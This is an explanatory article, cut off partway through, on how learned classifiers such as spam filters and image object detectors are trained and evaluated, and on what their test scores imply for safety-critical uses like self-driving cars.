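# From spam filters to self-driving cars: what successful machine learning shows about safety-critical use

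## What a learned classifier does, and what makes a system safety-critical

A learned classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories using a rule fitted to labelled examples rather than written by hand. It might sort emails into "spam" and "good mail", or patches of a camera image into "pedestrian", "car" and "nothing of interest". Learned classifiers have filtered email for more than two decades, and related models find objects in photographs well enough for everyday use. Carmakers and robotaxi companies now rely on similar models to decide whether a vehicle should brake. A mistake on the road can kill someone, whereas a mistake about an email usually wastes a minute. It is unclear how well success with email and photographs predicts performance in vehicles.

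### Fitting a rule to examples

Most classifiers are built by supervised learning. People supply inputs with the right answers, called labels, and an algorithm searches for a rule that gets from the inputs to the labels. *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999) is a small, old example of labeled data. It contains 4,601 emails collected at Hewlett-Packard Labs, 1,813 of them labeled spam. For each email, it records how often certain words and characters occur, as a percentage, and how long the runs of capital letters are. If a 200-word message contains "free" four times, its entry for "free" is 2.

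A simple model for such data multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The x's are the entries for one message, the w's are adjustable numbers called weights, and the score p is the model's estimate of the probability that the message is spam. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the score and the label disagree. The usual loss for this model is −ln p for a spam message and −ln(1 − p) for a good one. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the message is spam and 2.30 if it is good.

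The algorithm then moves each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. By calculus, the loss changes with the weight wᵢ at the rate (p − y)xᵢ, where y is 1 for spam and 0 for good mail. Suppose that "free" makes up 2 percent of the words in a spam message, and that the model gives this message a score of 0.30. The rate for the weight on "free" is (0.30 − 1) × 2 = −1.4, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.14, which raises the message's score to 0.36. After many passes through thousands of messages, words typical of spam tend to have positive weights and words typical of good mail negative ones.

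Image models train in much the same way but on a far larger scale. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The loss for such a network counts the objects it missed or misnamed and the errors in where it placed them. Training rarely reduces this loss to zero. Even a loss of zero would not guarantee correct results on new images, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit its training examples, including their accidental details.

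Developers therefore hold some labelled examples back from training and measure the model on those. One split of the Hewlett-Packard collection uses 3,000 messages for training and a random 1,601 for testing. Hopkins and colleagues report an error of about 7 percent, far below the 39 percent error of a program that called every message in the collection good mail. On 1,601 test messages, 7 percent is about 112 mistakes, and random sampling alone makes the error rate uncertain by a little over one percentage point either way.

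A benchmark is a public test set on which many teams compete. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks are now the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models, and new methods gain acceptance largely by beating the best previous score.

### When the target is rare

A plain error rate combines two kinds of mistake, though one may do far more harm than the other. A false positive is a false alarm, as when good mail lands in the spam folder or a car brakes for nothing. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to flag something that is there, as when spam reaches the inbox or a car does not detect a pedestrian.

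Take an invented detector and show it 10,000 separate road scenes, 50 of which have a pedestrian in the car's path.

| | Pedestrian in the path | Nobody in the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 (false negatives) | 9,855 (true negatives) | 9,860 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The detector is right in 9,900 scenes out of 10,000, an accuracy of 99 percent, but about two thirds of its alarms are false. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 45 / 140, or 32 percent. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector flags, here 45 / 50, or 90 percent. Accuracy hides both numbers because almost all the scenes are empty. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss all 50 pedestrians and still have an accuracy of 99.5 percent, higher than that of the detector in the table.

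Precision also depends on how common the target is, so a detector can have much higher precision in testing than on the road. The detector in the table gives a false alarm in just under 1 percent of empty scenes, but there are 199 empty scenes on the road for each scene with a pedestrian, so its precision there is only 32 percent. On a test set in which half of the 10,000 scenes contain a pedestrian, the same detector would give about 4,500 true alarms and 48 false ones, a precision of 99 percent. A developer might well build such a test set, because scenes with pedestrians are the interesting ones, and could report the higher figure in good faith.

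The balance between the two errors is partly a choice, because the model supplies a score and someone has to pick the threshold above which the system acts. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Hopkins and colleagues considered false positives very undesirable, and they report that a filter that marked no good message as spam in their data let through 20 to 25 percent of the spam, a recall of 75 to 80 percent. Most people would accept that for email. An emergency brake with the same recall would miss one in every four or five pedestrians, while a much lower threshold might make the car brake hard in front of traffic for no reason. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so to reduce both, the developer needs a better model or better information.

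The collection holds 2,788 good messages. Even if nobody had used those messages to choose the threshold, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of about one mistake per thousand good messages.

### What a test score covers

The Hewlett-Packard data have a problem unrelated to sample size. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the collection, the good messages came from filed work and personal mail, so the word "george" and the telephone area code 650 are signs of good mail. One of the collection's four creators is George Forman, and the laboratory was in Palo Alto, where the area code is 650. A filter trained on this collection may work very well for Forman, but there is no reason to expect the same for somebody in another city whose friends never mention a George. The filter would also treat "george" in a spam message as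 evidence that the message is good.

Testing doesn't reveal this problem, because the test messages are a random sample from the same collection, where "george" is as useful a clue as it was in training. The test error estimates the probability of a mistake on new examples from the source that produced the test set. If the examples in actual use come from a different source, the estimate may still be roughly right, but the test is no evidence that it is. The repository suggests either hiding such personal clues from the model or gathering a very wide collection of good mail, but somebody has to notice the problem before applying either remedy.

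Any difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. The difference can be small. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia do poorly on data from other hospitals. They also describe a learned controller for racing drones, which chooses actions instead of categories but has the same problem. It beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions easily outflew it.

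Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found that such changes still reduced performance even when models were trained with the methods then available for dealing with them. They used *WILDS*, a collection of test problems built around changes that occur in practice. Methods and training sets have advanced in the five years since, but part of the difficulty does not come from the methods. A camera image contains so many numbers that every new image is far from every earlier one, pixel by pixel, and the National Academies observe that this makes it hard even to define which inputs the training data cover. Existing models are also poor at recognising when an input falls outside that coverage, so a filter with no basis for judging a message may still give it a score of 0.97.

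Critics' standing complaints about benchmarks, as listed by Hardt (2025) in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, include poor transfer to the real world and researchers tuning their models to the test. A high test score is still good evidence of how a model will perform on data like the test data. That may be all the owner of a spam filter needs, since the filter processes a lot of mail and does little harm when it is wrong.

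### Harm, risk and tolerable risk

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or do other grave damage. The National Academies' examples include aircraft flight controls, radiation therapy machines and anti-lock brakes. Engineers who build these systems use a vocabulary that differs from everyday speech. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out that vocabulary.

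Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare disaster and a frequent mishap can carry comparable risk. The probability that a car harms a pedestrian depends on how often people step into its path, how often the system fails to respond, and the chance that the driver or pedestrian can still avoid or soften the collision. The classifier's miss rate affects only the second of these factors. A system can therefore be dangerous even with a very good classifier, or low-risk with a mediocre one if something else catches its mistakes.

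The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Some risk always remains, so ISO/IEC recommend that standards say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", in case the wearer takes the name for a guarantee. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so it is partly a social decision and changes over time. The National Academies note that the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today. In 2022, the fatality risk for commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

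Regulators are already deciding how safe automated cars must be. *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in August 2026 China issued a standard requiring a car that drives itself to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The standard takes effect in July 2027. Ordinary crash records include drivers who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still fall short of the standard. Whatever benchmark a regulator picks will concern harm on the road, not errors per image, and even an excellent image classifier has an error rate far above the failure rates that safety standards allow for critical components.

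### Who acts when the system fails

Since a learned model will sometimes be wrong, much depends on the fallback, which is whatever takes over when the model errs or is unsure. The usual scale of driving automation is based largely on what the fallback is. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published by ISO and the engineering association SAE, defines the scale's six levels. SAE's edition is numbered J3016.

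| Level | What the system does | Who must act when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or helps for a moment | The driver |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must supervise constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving under limited conditions | A person who stands ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its operating domain | The system itself |
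| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | The system itself |

An operating domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and road types in which a system may work. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that a driver using a Level 2 system is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. A Level 3 system can request that a person take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards to give them time to do so. A Level 4 system does not need anyone to be available to take over. ISO and SAE give the example of a driverless car that develops a fault in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for assistance. They call such a stable stop a minimal risk condition, and a Level 4 system must be able to reach one by itself.

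Automatic emergency braking doesn't fit the scale well. PAVE's chart lists it at Level 0, but the full text excludes it from the classification because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job.

The levels assign roles rather than measure how well anyone performs them, and ISO and SAE state that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. Formally, then, every Level 2 car has a human fallback at all times. But ISO/IEC tell designers to allow for predictable human behaviour, and rank instructions to the user below design changes and protective devices as ways of reducing risk, because people may not follow them. An instruction to keep watching the road when the car seems to be handling it well looks like an example. How far drivers follow it is an empirical question, and a pressing one because, according to Global Times, Level 2 systems have reached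 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles in China.

The level of automation also affects liability. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two of its models. The reasons include high cost and weak demand. Meanwhile, both companies are introducing more capable Level 2 systems, in which the software does more of the driving but the driver remains the fallback.

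The owner of a spam filter can set its threshold to avoid blocking good mail, tolerate the spam that gets through, and check the junk folder occasionally for misfiled messages. With a self-driving car, there is no such chance to catch mistakes afterwards. Which features of a successful low-stakes system carry over to a vehicle?

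## Spam filtering

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter simple enough to check with a pocket calculator. Paul Graham, a programmer, first spent about six months writing rules by hand. Searching for the single word "click" was enough to catch 79.7 percent of the spam in his collection, but it also flagged 1.2 percent of the good mail. The last few percent of the spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail. He then tried counting words instead, which immediately worked better than his rules.

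### Graham's filter, step by step

Graham began with two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of good mail. His program split every message into tokens, most of them words, and counted how often each token occurred in each collection. It included the headers, the lines above a message that record its sender, its route and the software that sent it. For each token it then estimated the probability that a message containing the token is spam:

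p = (b / B) / (b / B + 2g / G)

Here b and g are the token's counts in the spam and in the good mail, and B and G are the numbers of messages in the two collections. The program caps each fraction at 1. The 2 makes every occurrence in good mail count double, which Graham arrived at by trial and error as a guard against false positives. Suppose a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 50 times in 4,000 good ones. Without the doubling p would be 0.80, and with it p is 0.67, so the word is weaker evidence that a message is spam.

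A token that occurs in only one of the collections gets 0.99 or 0.01 instead of 1 or 0. A new token, or one with fewer than five occurrences after the doubling, gets 0.4. Graham reasoned that a word he had never seen in his mail was probably fairly innocent, because spammers use the same words over and over.

When a message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

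P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

If P is above 0.9, the program treats the message as spam.

The formula is easier to follow in odds. A token with p = 0.99 has odds of 0.99 / 0.01, or 99 to 1, in favour of spam, and the combined odds are the product of the fifteen tokens' odds. Graham gave the probabilities for one spam message with unusually mixed evidence. The table lists them, rounded, with their corresponding odds.

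| Points to spam | p | Odds | Points to good mail | p | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.990 | 99 | shortest | 0.047 | 1/20.2 |
| promotion | 0.990 | 99 | mandatory | 0.047 | 1/20.2 |
| republic | 0.990 | 99 | standardization | 0.073 | 1/12.6 |
| enter | 0.908 | 9.8 | sorry | 0.082 | 1/11.2 |
| quality | 0.892 | 8.3 | supported | 0.090 | 1/10.1 |
| investment | 0.857 | 6.0 | people's | 0.090 | 1/10.1 |
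| valuable | 0.823 | 4.7 | organization | 0.125 | 1/7.0 |
| | | | very | 0.148 | 1/5.8 |

The seven tokens on the left multiply to odds of about 2.2 billion to 1 for spam. The eight on the right divide these odds by about 237 million, which leaves 9.285 to 1, or a probability of 9.285 / 10.285. Graham gives this probability as 0.9027, so the filter barely caught the message. If "madam" had been a neutral word, the odds would have been 99 times lower and the message would have reached his inbox.

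Some of the evidence was also wrong. "Enter" had a high score because it appears in unsubscribe instructions, but in this message it had an innocent meaning. Graham thought the method could tolerate quite a few such mistakes, because it combines fifteen tokens and no single one decides the result. That is true of most spam. Another message he received while writing had more than fifteen tokens at 0.99.

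The formula makes two false assumptions. One is that a message is as likely to be spam as not before the program looks at it. Graham chose this because the share of spam in his mail changed from hour to hour. For a user with one spam message in ten, the right starting odds are 1 to 9. They would lower the final odds of spam from 9.285 to about 1.03, a probability of 0.51, and the filter would deliver the message. The pedestrian detector in the previous section had the same problem, since the probability that an alarm was correct depended on how rare pedestrians were.

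The other assumption is that tokens occur independently of each other within spam and within good mail. In Graham's data "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, which the formula combines into 0.9997. But a message with one of these words is more likely to contain the other, so the second adds less evidence than the formula assumes. Graham concedes this in *Plan for Spam FAQ* but says the method works well anyway. It can work because a filter only has to score spam higher than good mail, and it may do that even when its probabilities are badly off. Graham noticed that few messages scored in the middle, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. But because the double counting pushes scores towards 0 and 1, a score of 0.999 doesn't mean that one in a thousand messages with that score is good.

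### Tests by developers and by outsiders

*Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) discusses an earlier filter that Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin published in 1998. It caught 92 percent of spam but lost 1.16 percent of good mail, or one good message in 86, which is too many for most people. Graham's own filter caught 99.5 percent of spam and lost none of about 4,000 good messages. He attributed the gap to several differences. Pantel and Lin had trained on only 160 spam and 466 good messages, had ignored the headers, and had not biased the filter against false positives. These explanations are an expert's guesses, since he hadn't rerun their program.

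In the same year, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft Research published a similar filter in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They trained it on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it caught 94.3 percent of the junk. After they added about 35 typical phrases and 20 other clues, such as the hour of arrival and the type of address the sender used, it caught 98.3 percent and lost no good mail. However, their percentages imply that only 76 of the test messages were good mail, so the true rate of lost good mail could still be almost 4 percent.

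Graham's later results cover more mail. In the month to 10 January 2003 he received about 1,750 spam messages, and his filter let four through. By then it had wrongly caught five good messages out of about 7,740, or 0.06 percent, leaving out a few that he found hard to classify as spam or legitimate mail. With only five mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.15 percent, and Graham himself didn't trust the figure. It also comes from one programmer's mail, which he worried might be especially easy to filter.

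Two of the five were newsletters from companies that had switched to commercial mailing services that month, which made their messages look like spam. This is a small case of distribution shift, and the companies weren't trying to fool anybody. Another was a message from Egypt, written all in capitals. Graham had recently made the filter case-sensitive, which improved it overall, but the older version would have let this message through. An update can improve a learned system on average and still introduce a new mistake.

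Independent tests came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports on 53 filters and four collections with 318,482 messages in all. Each filter received the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. It classified each message and gave it a score, then received the correct answer, as if from a perfectly diligent user. Three of the collections were private inboxes, and their owners ran the filters themselves so that nobody could tune a filter to those messages. The fourth collection was public. It combined Enron employees' email, which a US regulator had released during an investigation, with recent spam that the organisers had altered to look as if it had been sent to the same people.

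The best filter overall came from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia and used data compression. It built one statistical model of the character sequences in spam and another of those in good mail, then compared how well each would compress a new message. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* gives its results for each collection. The middle columns of the table show the filter's errors at the threshold its developers had chosen. The last column shows how much spam it would have missed if the threshold had been adjusted afterward so that the filter lost exactly 0.1 percent of good mail.

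| Collection | Good mail lost | Spam missed | Spam missed at 0.1% good mail lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (Enron) | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.78% |
| Private, "Mr. X" | 1.52% | 0.34% | 9.72% |
| Private, "S. B." | 0.16% | 11.74% | 12.13% |
| Private, "T. M." | 0.36% | 3.43% | 10.31% |

With the same program and setting, Mr. X would have lost one good message in 66 and S. B. one in 625. A threshold that suits one person's mail can therefore be quite wrong for another's. The public result alone would also have led someone to expect too much of the filter on private mail. At the strict setting, it missed at least five times as much spam in every private inbox as in the public collection, even though Cormack and Lynam's preliminary view was that the public collection differed from the private ones no more than they differed among themselves.

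Cormack also found that popular open-source filters did well, but "not nearly so well or nearly so poorly as reported elsewhere". Many of the earlier claims evidently depended as much on the mail and the method of testing as on the filters.

### What "99.9 percent" leaves open

Gmail's figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check them. On the company's Gmail blog, Umapathy and Somanchi (2015) reported that spam made up less than 0.1 percent of the average inbox and that less than 0.05 percent of wanted mail landed in the spam folder. Van Allen (2015) repeated both figures correctly but turned the first into a blocking rate in the headline, *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*. An inbox with one spam message among 1,000 is 0.1 percent spam, however much spam the filter blocked. If spammers had sent this user 1,000 messages, the filter missed 0.1 percent of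 them, but if they had sent ten, it missed 10 percent.

Two years later, Somanchi (2017) claimed "more than 99% accuracy" in *New Built-In Gmail Protections to Combat Malware in Attachments*, a figure that depends on the mix of spam and good mail. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* now claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing attempts and malware, which is the share of bad messages stopped. The three claims measure different things, so they don't show a trend.

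The current page gives no false-positive rate, and a high blocking rate alone is not much of an achievement. NIST's *Proceedings* (2007) list twelve participating groups in the 2007 round of TREC, where a filter from Tufts University already blocked 99.94 percent of spam, missing only 29 of 50,199 messages. According to NIST, the same filter lost 191 of 25,220 good messages, or one in 132. If its threshold had been set to lose only one good message in 1,000, it would have missed about 6 percent of the spam.

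Google's 2015 false-positive rate of 0.05 percent is about one-fifteenth of the rate at which the Tufts filter lost good mail, and is the more impressive of the two figures from that year. It is plausible because Gmail handles mail for a vast number of people and can use their complaints, whereas the TREC filters had to work without network access and so could not look up known spammers while they ran. But users who never open the spam folder don't report the good mail in it, so the false-positive rate is the harder of the two to measure, and Google has not explained how it measured it.

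The 99.9 percent figure also covers very different kinds of message. If one unwanted message in 2,000 were a carefully written phishing attempt, Gmail could miss all of them and still block 99.95 percent of unwanted messages. Google says that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If these are 99.9 percent of the spam sent to Gmail users, about 10,000 a minute still get through, or some 14 million a day.

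### The price of a lost message

How strict a filter should be depends on what its two errors cost. Let delivering a spam message cost 1 and losing a good message cost C, and suppose that a message is spam with probability p. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because with probability 1 − p the message was good. Delivering it has an expected cost of p. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p)C < p,  that is, when  p > C / (1 + C)

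If losing a good message is as bad as delivering a spam, the filter should flag messages whose probability of being spam is above 0.5. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.999. Graham thought that for most users losing good mail was about 10 times as bad. That ratio gives a threshold of 0.91, close to the 0.9 he used, although he didn't derive his threshold this way. Sahami and colleagues required 99.9 percent certainty before their filter called anything junk, which corresponds to a ratio of 999. If a filter must never lose a good message, the ratio is infinite and the threshold is 1, so the filter can't flag anything.

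The formula works only if p is an actual probability, which a word-counting filter's scores are not. Sahami and colleagues doubted their own filter's probabilities for this reason, and kept the 99.9 percent threshold because it looked reasonable when they examined the scores. A developer with enough labelled mail can instead count both kinds of error at each possible threshold and choose the threshold whose errors do the least total harm.

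C is also hard to determine. Cormack and Lynam declined to choose a value for it. They compared the two error rates to a car's deaths per 100 million kilometres and its fuel use per 100 kilometres, which designers want to keep low but which make no sense to add together. The harm a lost message does depends on its contents and on whether the user finds it in time. Graham observed that people with a very good filter are more likely to ignore everything it catches. As the filter improves, its remaining false positives are therefore more likely to stay lost. A driver who supervises a car that almost never errs may similarly stop paying attention.

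SpamBayes, an open-source program that grew out of Graham's essay, has a third class besides spam and good mail, "unsure", for messages that score between a lower and an upper threshold. It measures the evidence for spam and the evidence for good mail separately before combining them, so a message with strong evidence of both, like the one with "madam" and "shortest", tends to score near the middle.

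The same argument extends to the unsure folder. Suppose each message there carries a loss of u for the user's time in checking it. Putting a message in the folder minimizes the expected loss when u is less than both p and (1 − p)C, that is, when p lies between u and 1 − u/C. With u = 0.2 and C = 10, the filter should deliver messages below 0.2, flag those above 0.98 and leave the rest to the user. The upper threshold has risen from 0.91 to 0.98, so the filter loses less good mail, but the user spends a little time checking the folder. TREC required a yes or a no for every message, so SpamBayes got no credit for its "unsure" answer.

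Gmail does something similar for phishing. Google's Workspace security whitepaper describes a model that delays suspicious messages, on average fewer than 0.05 percent of the total, for a more thorough check. Email can wait a few minutes, but a car approaching a pedestrian has perhaps a second or two, so when a classification is uncertain, the car has to do something like slow down at once.

### Spammers and the people who report them

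Graham would have called spam a solved problem if it had stayed the same, but spammers keep changing it to get past filters. An obvious trick is to misspell incriminating words. This defeats a hand-written list until somebody adds the new spelling. A filter that keeps updating its word counts learns the new spelling from the next batch of labelled spam, and the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence than the correct word because hardly anyone but spammers uses it.

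Spammers can also pad a message with innocent text. Graham argued in his FAQ that random padding would fail because his filter uses only the fifteen most telling tokens, which would not include a neutral word such as "onion". The padding would have to consist of words typical of the recipient's good mail, such as friends' nicknames, which a spammer has no way of knowing. Pu, Webb and Kolesnikov (2006), however, listed added legitimate text among the ways to confuse statistical filters. Graham's defence holds for a filter that uses a few tokens and learns from one person's mail, but it is weaker for a filter that uses every word or applies the same counts to everyone.

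One spam message got past Graham's filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the name of his friend Morris. Words like these mark good mail for a particular person, so he wanted every user to have a separate filter. The word "george" made the test on the Hewlett-Packard collection misleading for strangers, but a filter trained and used on one person's mail can rely on such clues safely. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for writing to Graham. Separate filters also make it harder for spammers to test their messages. Graham mentions a company that would run a customer's mailing through a popular filter and tell the customer whether it would get through. That service is no use if every recipient's filter is different.

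In 2002, Paul Graham predicted that filters would reduce spam to a line of neutral text and a link. Within months he received such a message from someone who claimed to have just finished a homepage, and it was one of the four spams his filter missed. Even so, *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) found that the newer collections were no harder to filter than the previous year's and that the best filters had improved. This comparison covers only one year, and spammers in 2006 had little reason to try to evade experimental filters.

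In 2023 Google announced that Gmail had adopted RETVec, a component that turns text into numbers for the classifier, to deal with disguised words. RETVec works from the characters of a word and is trained to give misspelled words nearly the same numbers as correct ones. The classifier can therefore treat a new misspelling much like the word it imitates from the first example, whereas Graham's program has no information about the misspelling until some examples have come in.

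Language models have made it easy to write a different message for every recipient, using details from the recipient's public pages. This weakens Graham's argument that spammers can't know which words to use. But rewriting a message does not change the server that sends it or the site it links to, and filters have used both as evidence since the early days.

Filters keep up with new spam because users supply fresh labels. Umapathy and Somanchi explain that each click on "Report spam" or "Not spam" helps train Gmail's filter. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* also show honest senders, such as banks and airlines, what percentage of their messages recipients have marked as spam, so they can change their mailings.

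These labels come late and contain errors. In 2006 the TREC organisers compared filters that got each correct answer at once with filters that got it only after an average of 500 to 1,000 further messages. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* compares filters by the chance that they score a random spam message below a random good one. For the filter that did best with instant answers, the delay raised this chance more than sixfold, from 0.0295 to 0.1914 percent. Cormack and Lynam had already found that people overlook some of a filter's mistakes. Mr. X had reported the mistakes he noticed to his filter, but a careful recheck found 421 spam messages still labelled as good mail. If those labels had not been corrected, the best filters in the 2005 tests would have appeared to lose more than ten times as much good mail as they really did.

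Apart from deliberately altered images, which the next section covers, self-driving cars don't face an adversary who keeps changing the input to avoid detection, as spammers do. But a spam filter can learn from mistakes that reach users because those mistakes do little harm, whereas a carmaker can't let cars hit people to find out which ones the detector misses.

### Overload on 24 January 2026

On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checking failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the classifier. *Incident affecting Gmail* (Google, 2026) reports that one of the components that analyse incoming mail developed a temporary fault, and other parts of the system resent the failed requests, as designed. The retries overloaded the spam-checking services, which made more requests fail and triggered further retries, so the overload lasted much longer than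 the original fault.

Retries can multiply quickly when several layers of a system make them. If each of three stacked layers tries a request three times, a single message can cause 27 requests at the bottom layer. Google's monitoring alerted its engineers after ten minutes. They added computing capacity, switched off some functions to reduce the load, and changed the retry rules.

During the incident, Gmail delivered messages it had not fully checked and added a banner that began "Be careful with this message" and stated that Gmail had not scanned it. Some advertising and social messages lacked their usual labels, and some mail arrived late, usually by ten minutes or less. Google reported that no mail was lost or wrongly delivered. It did not say how many people the failure affected or whether any of them opened something harmful.

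When the filter failed, the fallback was a person who had a warning and plenty of time, which is adequate for most email. Tests like TREC's would not have predicted the failure, because they measure how well a filter judges the messages it examines. A car's object detector also runs on hardware that can overload, and a delay is much more serious there because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 139 metres in ten seconds.

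### When a filtering error is serious

Most of the legitimate mail that Graham's filter wrongly blocked was mail he did not need, such as newsletters, a delayed-order notice and a party reminder. Statistical filters tend to err on messages that resemble spam, and these are usually the least important. But a hospital letter can resemble spam too if it comes from an automated system, asks for urgent action and contains a link. Umapathy and Somanchi acknowledged that bank statements and airline receipts sometimes ended up in the spam folder. At a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, a person who gets 20 wanted messages a day loses three or four of them a year. If one of them gives the date of an operation, the hospital believes it has told the patient, and the patient has no reason to check the spam folder.

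Missing a phishing message is worse than blocking a good one. A message that tricks someone into giving away a bank password can do far more harm than the loss of a newsletter. If delivering it is 100 times as bad as losing a good message, C is 0.01 and the threshold drops to about 0.01, so the filter should stop anything with even a slight chance of being phishing. That threshold would make email useless if it applied to all mail. A filter with one score and one threshold can't handle both ordinary spam and phishing, and Gmail doesn't rely on one. In addition to the delayed check, Gmail can warn users when they click on a suspicious link and open attachments in an isolated environment to see what they do. New attacks appear quickly. According to Google's whitepaper, 63 percent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

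Google uses a simple rule for the most dangerous attachments. Somanchi writes that Gmail blocks file types with a high potential for harm, including executable programs and JavaScript files. The rule blocks even a harmless script that a programmer emails to a colleague, regardless of the rest of the message. Google accepts these false positives because a single miss could give an attacker control of the recipient's computer.

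## Finding objects in photographs

A spam filter gives one answer per message, but an object detector has to work out how many objects are in an image. It returns a list of boxes, each with four numbers for its position and size, a label such as "person" or "bicycle", and a score between 0 and 1. The list may be empty or have dozens of entries. A detector can therefore fail in more ways than a spam filter. It can miss an object, put a box where there is no object, choose the wrong label, misplace the box or mark the same object twice.

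### Overlap and average precision

Testers compare a detector's boxes with boxes people have drawn by hand. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The traditional rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5 and would count this box as right. A threshold of 0.75 would count it as wrong, although anyone looking at the picture would agree the detector had found the pedestrian.

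The same error in pixels lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. A box that is 4 pixels off to one side has an IoU of 0.82 if the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide, but only 0.43 if the pedestrian is farther away and 10 pixels wide.

Precision and recall depend on the threshold, as they did for spam. Average precision combines the results at all thresholds into one number. In the example below, a detector returns five boxes for a photograph of four people. The boxes are listed from the highest score to the lowest.

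| Rank | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | Right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | Wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | Right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | Wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Average precision adds up the precision at each right box and divides by the number of people:

AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.6875

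The 0 stands for the fourth person, whom the detector doesn't find at any threshold.

Two detectors can have the same average precision and behave quite differently. Suppose a second detector's right boxes are at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 12. Its precision at those ranks is 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/3, which again averages 0.6875. This detector finds all four people but also draws eight false boxes. A car using the first detector might hit somebody, while a car using the second might brake for nothing. Average precision also ignores false boxes ranked below the last right one, so the first detector could add a hundred of them without lowering its score.

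Benchmarks pool the boxes from all test images before ranking them, and most then smooth the result. A common method replaces the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision at that level or any higher one, then averages over 101 evenly spaced levels. For the first detector, this gives 0.691 instead of 0.6875.

### What a COCO score means

Most published scores come from a benchmark called COCO, short for Common Objects in Context. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), it has over 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 categories, 80 of which are used in the detection test. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced the collection, describes deliberately searching for images of objects in their natural surroundings. An average image contains 7.7 objects, compared with fewer than 3 in the older ImageNet and PASCAL VOC collections.

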